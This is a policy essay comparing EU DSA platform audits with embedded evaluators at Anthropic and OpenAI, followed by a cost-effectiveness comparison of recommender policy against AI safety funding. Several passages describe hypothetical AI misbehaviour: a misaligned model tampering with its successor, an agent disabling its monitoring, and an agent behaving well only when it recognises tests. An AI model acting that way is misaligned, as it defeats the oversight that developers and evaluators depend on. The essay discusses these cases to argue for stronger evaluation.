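In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), cites banking as a precedent because bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. It does not mention platform audits, though it would have been an obvious place to do so if the DSA were an important model for overseeing AI companies.

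Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

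A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

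| | DSA audit | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Compulsory every year | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The platform | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Data and premises, but auditors rarely test the algorithm | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope, for six weeks (Transluce) or four months (Apollo Research) |
| Main question | Did the platform meet its duties, largely by its own benchmarks? | How large are the risks? | Do models subvert controls (Apollo Research), and do OpenAI's own tests catch deception (Transluce)? |
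| What the public sees | The report without confidential material | METR's report, after redactions | Public reports, with Apollo Research free to explain the limits on its work |

Evaluators need this access because testing a finished product reveals only some of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Test accounts on the public version of ChatGPT can't reveal those procedures or damage done before release.

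Even deep access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. But METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. DSA auditors should publish a similar table, because readers of EY's reports on Meta can't tell what the confidential annexes contain or how much the conclusions depend on them.

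Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses these ties and says it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' employees. Platform regulation is more useful here because X still had to hire another auditor when it replaced its critical one, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR and hire nobody. But the DSA audits show that a legal duty alone would not be enough. A law for AI companies should also stop them from dismissing a critical evaluator early, and let evaluators use their own criteria instead of the company's benchmarks.

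The methods transfer less well than the legal lessons. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of independent trials. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs roughly

n = 3 ÷ p

trials. If 5% of the videos in a feed are harmful, 60 videos are enough. If an AI agent tries to disable its monitoring in one task out of 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 tasks. And if the agent recognises tests and behaves well during them, no number will be enough. DSA auditors can compare how much harm users met before and after a platform acted, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

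DSA enforcement is also slow. The Commission took 33 months to reach its preliminary finding on TikTok's rabbit holes, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. Evaluators already working inside the company can raise a problem before the next model is finished, but only a regulator could force the company to delay it.

People who already know the DSA can still help with AI oversight. They could press the Commission to treat ChatGPT's conversations as a related system, and check whether OpenAI's first risk assessment covers them. Someone without that background whose main concern is advanced AI would do better to follow Shah's advice and work directly on the rules for AI developers.

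## Estimating cost-effectiveness against other AI safety work

Shah's advice to work directly on AI assumes that an hour or a dollar does more good there than in platform policy. Vendrov and Nixon tried to test this assumption quantitatively in 2019. Spending on AI safety has since grown to more than a hundred times the figure they used, and experiments have tested some of the harms they assumed, so both sides of their comparison need updating.

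### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

The method comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the comparison into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go towards it. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Together they give

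good done per extra dollar = (value of solving the problem × share solved by doubling the effort) ÷ current spending

Current spending matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. If doubling a field's annual spending would solve 1% of its problem, that 1% costs $10 million in a field with annual spending of $10 million, and $1 billion in a field with annual spending of $1 billion.

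Problems differ so much on these factors that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points represent a tenfold increase. It therefore adds the three scores instead of multiplying them.

| Points | Scale: QALYs saved a year | Neglectedness: annual spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
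| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, equals one year of life in full health. Scale scores go up to 16. Neglectedness can also be scored by the number of full-time staff, with 8 points for 100 people and 6 for 1,000. If the two methods give different neglectedness scores, the lower one counts.

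80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a gap of four points or more between two problems' scores and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. It also warns that people can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. For example, "runs of diet videos shown to teenagers" would probably outscore "social media".

### The 2019 estimate

Vendrov and Nixon began with the time people spend on recommenders. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million. They settled on a total of 2.4 billion, which is equivalent to 100 million people using a recommender at every moment of the day and night:

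2.4 billion hours a day ÷ 24 = 100 million person-years of use a year

They then assumed that better recommenders would make this time 1% better, so the world was losing 1 million QALYs a year.

The time estimate is probably too low now, partly because it leaves out TikTok. If the reported average of 137 minutes a day applied to all 135.9 million TikTok users in the EU, they would add about 310 million hours a day. The 1% figure has much weaker support. Vendrov and Nixon called it conservative but cited no measurement, and the later experiments that changed adults' feeds found no detectable effect on well-being. One reader of their essay found it hard to compare QALYs from better articles with QALYs from not having malaria.

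They estimated the effect on AI risk separately. They took two figures from 80,000 Hours, a scale of 3 billion QALYs a year for AI risk and a 2017 estimate that doubling the $10 million then spent on it each year would cut the risk by about 1%. They guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of the alignment problem for AGI. Multiplying the two percentages gave a 0.01 to 0.1% cut in AI risk.

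| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders, direct effects | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Recommenders, through their effect on AI risk | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |
| AI risk itself | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |

The middle row has a mistake. On the 80,000 Hours scale, 0.01 to 0.1% earns 0 to 2 points for solvability, so the total should be 21 to 25. There is also no obvious reason to multiply by 1% again if solving recommenders really would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment. Without that step, the estimate would be 100 times higher, solvability would score 4 to 6, and the total would be 25 to 29, possibly higher than for AI risk itself.

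Vendrov and Nixon thought their estimate of 1 million QALYs could easily be a hundred times too high or too low. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and the two put the chance that their whole model was badly wrong at about 30%.

*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* explains how adding logarithmic scores can introduce further errors. Suppose a factor is equally likely to be 1 or 100. Averaging the two scores gives the score for 10, but the average value is about 50. The factors may also be linked. If the most harmful feeds are also the most profitable, companies will resist changes to those feeds the most, and treating scale and solvability as independent will make the work look better than it is.

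### Staff and money in both fields

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate for 2022 was 400. Both figures are rough. Readers pointed out that the count misses many academics and anyone whose employer doesn't use the label "AI safety", but includes some people at broad policy institutes who mostly work on other things. It also lists one organisation, Apart Research, twice.

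AI safety funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of the field's main funders, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some grants twice but leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

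No comparable count exists for recommender policy. The nearest figure is in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which puts the cost of all its DSA work in 2025 at €46.14 million. The equivalent of about 138 full-time staff supervised the largest services. That work also covers counterfeit goods and illegal content. From its supervision budget, the Commission paid €5 million for expertise on intellectual property and €1 million for support from its own centre on algorithms. National regulators, universities and campaign groups also work on feeds, and platforms employ their own compliance staff.

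With these figures, AI safety's neglectedness score falls from 8 to about 3.5 and its total from 27 to 22.5. Vendrov and Nixon's neglectedness score of 6 to 8 for recommenders still looks reasonable. But if better feeds improve people's time on them by 0.1% instead of 1%, recommenders' scale score drops by two points and their total becomes 18 to 21. AI safety then leads by 1.5 to 4.5 points, which ranges from a narrow lead to a fairly clear one.

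AI safety's lower score comes entirely from the neglectedness factor, and *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. The objection has some force here because new models keep making new research possible. In 2017, for example, nobody could study how a capable chatbot behaves when it recognises a test. Returns in AI safety may therefore have fallen less than its budget suggests.

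### A $10 million policy effort

A funder chooses between projects, not whole problems. Suppose one offers $10 million for research, legal work and advocacy to make platforms rank by what users say they want. The following assumptions are purely illustrative:

- The rule covers 20% of the world's use of recommenders.
- It makes that time 0.1% better. For someone who scrolls for two hours a day, this is worth about 44 minutes of healthy life a year.
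- The effort has a 10% chance of success.
- If it succeeds, the rule arrives three years earlier than it otherwise would have.

The expected benefit is

100 million × 0.20 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 3 = 6,000 QALYs

or about $1,700 per QALY. At the often-quoted price of $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets, and 35 QALYs per life, nets cost about $140 per QALY.

The three-year figure comes from Vendrov and Nixon, who thought that companies would eventually align their recommenders anyway and that outsiders could only speed this up. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make it happen three years sooner. With their other numbers, that would be worth 3 million QALYs, 500 times as much as the policy effort. The policy estimate is lower because it assumes a tenth of the wellbeing gain, a fifth of the coverage and a one-in-ten chance of success.

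A new ranking rule could also make feeds worse. If there is a 40% chance that it does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, the expected benefit shrinks to a fifth (60% minus 40%), or 1,200 QALYs at about $8,300 each. The other assumptions matter just as much:

| Assumption changed | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | $1,700 |
| 40% chance of equal harm | 1,200 | $8,300 |
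| Time on feeds becomes 1% better | 60,000 | $170 |
| Time on feeds becomes 0.01% better | 600 | $17,000 |
| Rule arrives six months earlier, not three years | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Rule covers 2% of use, for instance only minors | 600 | $17,000 |

The estimate counts only how people feel while using a feed. If a rule helped teenagers sleep longer, most of the benefit would come outside that time, and 0.1% could be far too low. The same is true if calmer feeds made politics less hostile.

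### Breaking even with AI safety

About 8 billion people are alive. If each has 35 QALYs left on average, human extinction would mean losing 280 billion QALYs, without counting future generations. If the policy effort gains 6,000 QALYs, the same $10 million would do more good in AI safety if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 2 in 100 million (6,000 divided by 280 billion). If the policy effort gains only 1,200 QALYs, the threshold is about 4 in a billion. Anyone who also counts future generations, as 80,000 Hours does, will get a far lower threshold.

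One of Coefficient Giving's recent grants is the right size for comparison. It gave an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Nobody can calculate how much such an institute will affect the risk of extinction, but the 2017 figures give a rough idea of what AI safety funding might achieve in general.

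In 2017 an extra $10 million would have doubled the field's spending. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, that would have removed 1% of a problem costing 3 billion QALYs a year, a benefit of 30 million QALYs. This is 5,000 times the policy effort's 6,000. In 2026 another $10 million adds only about 0.5% to the field's spending. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling achieves about as much as the last. The benefit is then

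log₂(1,860 ÷ 1,850) × 1% × 3 billion ≈ 233,000 QALYs

This is equivalent to cutting extinction risk by about 8 in 10 million, which is still nearly 40 times what the policy effort achieves. But growth in funding has removed more than 99% of the advantage AI safety had in 2017.

The 40-fold advantage is a guess that depends on another guess. The real advantage is smaller if the total should include AI companies' own safety spending, and larger if researchers now have better opportunities than in 2017. Safety work can also backfire. One reader thought Vendrov and Nixon underrated the risk that alignment work would make AI more capable sooner. If the safety work had a 40% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, the $10 million would be worth about 47,000 QALYs, or eight times as much as the policy effort if that had no such risk.

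### Distrust of tiny probabilities

Some people reject this whole way of comparing projects. No experiment could distinguish a cut in extinction risk of 2 in 100 million from no cut at all, or from a small increase. The result also depends mostly on how much is at stake, so an advocate can win almost any comparison by describing a big enough disaster. 80,000 Hours shares part of this worry, cautioning that such estimates aren't robust and that an incomplete model can mislead people who would have done better with common sense. It doesn't believe its own scores when they imply that one problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another.

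However, the probability is tiny partly because $10 million is a small share of the $1.85 billion the field spends in a year. At the break-even rate, the full amount would cut the risk of extinction by about 4 in a million, which is a small reduction to expect if AI poses a serious danger at all. Someone who prefers the policy effort has to think that a year of work by the entire field achieves less than that, or that the last $10 million achieves far less than the average.

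The policy effort's numbers are also guesses, but an experiment on a platform could check one of the most important, the wellbeing gain. No such experiment is possible for extinction. A funder who has seen many confident estimates turn out to be wrong could reasonably accept a lower expected benefit in return for finding out whether the funding worked, though a fortyfold difference is a lot to give up for that.

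Recommender policy might also reduce AI risk indirectly, through better-informed politicians or legal tools that regulators can reuse. If the $10 million effort cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, it would gain another 2,800 QALYs, nearly half its direct benefit. If it instead raised the risk by about 2 in 100 million, perhaps because good feeds made people trust AI too much, the harm would cancel the direct benefit.

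But indirect effects don't help recommender policy much in a comparison with direct work on AI safety. Suppose money spent on recommender policy reduces AI risk a tenth as well as money spent directly on AI safety. That adds about 23,000 QALYs and brings the total to 29,000, an eighth of the 233,000 from direct spending. To match direct spending, recommender policy would have to be about 97% as effective at reducing AI risk. A person who expects better feeds to greatly benefit AI safety therefore has a strong reason to work on AI safety directly.

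### How much time is left

In 2024 Segerie suggested that work on recommenders might suit people who expect AI to take more than ten years to transform society. Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants also expects it sooner than before, citing fast technical progress, coding agents and AI companies' revenue, but remains uncertain. Some forecasters still expect it to take decades.

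Rules for feeds are slow by comparison. The Commission took 33 months to reach even a preliminary finding on TikTok's rabbit holes. Suppose a campaign that starts in January 2027 gets its rule into force after four years instead of seven, so the benefits come between 2031 and 2033. If there is an even chance that AI will by then have changed daily life so much that the rule no longer matters, the expected benefit halves to 3,000 QALYs. Several of the other assumptions could reduce the estimate by more, so short timelines don't rule out work to improve feeds for their users. Segerie similarly argued that even someone who sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe should care about society in the other 80% of cases.

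Ten years is a more sensible minimum for the indirect route, because better feeds would have to improve policy before governments and companies make their most important decisions about AI. If those decisions come in 2030, a feed rule that starts in 2031 can't influence them, but work on existing duties, such as improving OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT, can.

### Choosing between particular projects

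The $10 million campaign is only an average of many possible activities, and some of them should be far more cost-effective than others. If the rule is worth 60,000 QALYs once it succeeds, a smaller project's value is

change in the chance of success × 60,000 QALYs

A $100,000 outside audit would match the campaign's cost-effectiveness if it raised the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and would match the estimate for AI safety if it raised the chance by about 4 points. An audit that tests the exact remedy the Commission is discussing with TikTok might raise it that much, but an audit of a random platform won't.

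| Project | What extra work could change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | The evidence in an open case | Platforms ban test accounts, and results go out of date |
| Data-access applications | Whether anyone knows how much harm ranking does | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |
| Audit standards | How auditors test every very large platform each year | The Commission has to adopt them |
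| New laws | What platforms must do by default | Years of negotiation, then enforcement |
| Technical safety research | Whether developers can understand and control their models | Few people can lead it, and success is hard to measure |
| Frontier AI policy | What the developers of the most capable models must do | AI is advancing faster than governments usually legislate |

Among the recommender projects, audit standards look best at the moment, because a single change would apply to all the largest platforms and the Commission is already asking for evidence. A detailed proposal might take an expert a few weeks. At a cost of $10,000, it would be as cost-effective as AI safety work if it raised the chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. That is a small increase, though the estimate optimistically assumes that better audits would improve feeds as much as the rule would.

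Data access, by contrast, is valuable mainly for the information it provides, and the table of assumptions shows how much that could be worth. If internal records showed that ranking makes people's time on feeds 1% worse, a rule to fix it would be ten times as valuable as assumed here, whereas if they showed no harm, funders could stop funding this work. But applications are slow, so the most useful step now is probably to write a model application and share it with all other applicants.

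New laws are the hardest to justify, because the EU already has more rules than it can enforce. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that enforce them. TikTok's recommender has to comply with four of these laws, under different regulators and conflicting deadlines. Improving the wording of a bill that is already moving is an exception. The KIDS Act will probably go ahead in some form with or without one more campaigner, but someone who gets "primary weight" defined by its measured effect on the feed could prevent years of evasion.

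Enforcement also varies greatly by country. Zenner and Koomen report that Germany's data protection authorities issued 416 fines in 2024 and Spain's issued 281, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. The choice of country therefore deserves as much care as the argument when planning a complaint about profiling.

Technical safety research now attracts grants far larger than the Commission's entire DSA budget. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. A donor with $50,000 will hardly affect either. But small projects still run short of money. Manifund describes a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai that funded 33 of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58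 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. A small donor who can judge such projects may do much better than the average used to estimate the 233,000 QALYs.

### How a person's skills change the answer

For someone choosing a job, money is a poor measure of how crowded a field is. Coefficient Giving names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact, and sees more promising projects in AI safety than people to work on them. The European Commission has also been short of staff. In April 2025 it had 127 people working on the DSA, Euronews reported, against a target of 200. It hired 80 during 2025, but later than planned, and spent €15.65 million less on supervision than it had forecast. More than half of the underspend was on staff. A good data scientist who applied early would have helped with this shortage, which a donation wouldn't have solved.

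Scoring AI safety by its 1,100 staff instead of its budget raises its neglectedness score from 3.5 to about 5.9 and its total from 22.5 to about 25. That puts it at least four points ahead of work on recommendation algorithms, so the case for AI safety is stronger for a typical worker than for a typical donor.

Few people are typical, though. 80,000 Hours adds up to four points for personal fit, because the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. Four points equal a factor of 100, which is more than the fortyfold advantage estimated for money spent on AI safety. An engineer who could run a six-month experiment on YouTube's ranking and has no interest in AI models should probably stay at YouTube.

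Such a large difference in fit must be rare if, as Shah argued, the two fields need similar skills. A lawyer who is outstanding at DSA enforcement would probably be at least good at overseeing AI developers. If that lawyer scores 4 for platforms and 2 for AI, the difference amounts to a factor of ten, which is too little to close the gap. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, may also need the lawyer more. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 50 people there work on AI safety, roughly a third of the number who supervise DSA compliance at the Commission.
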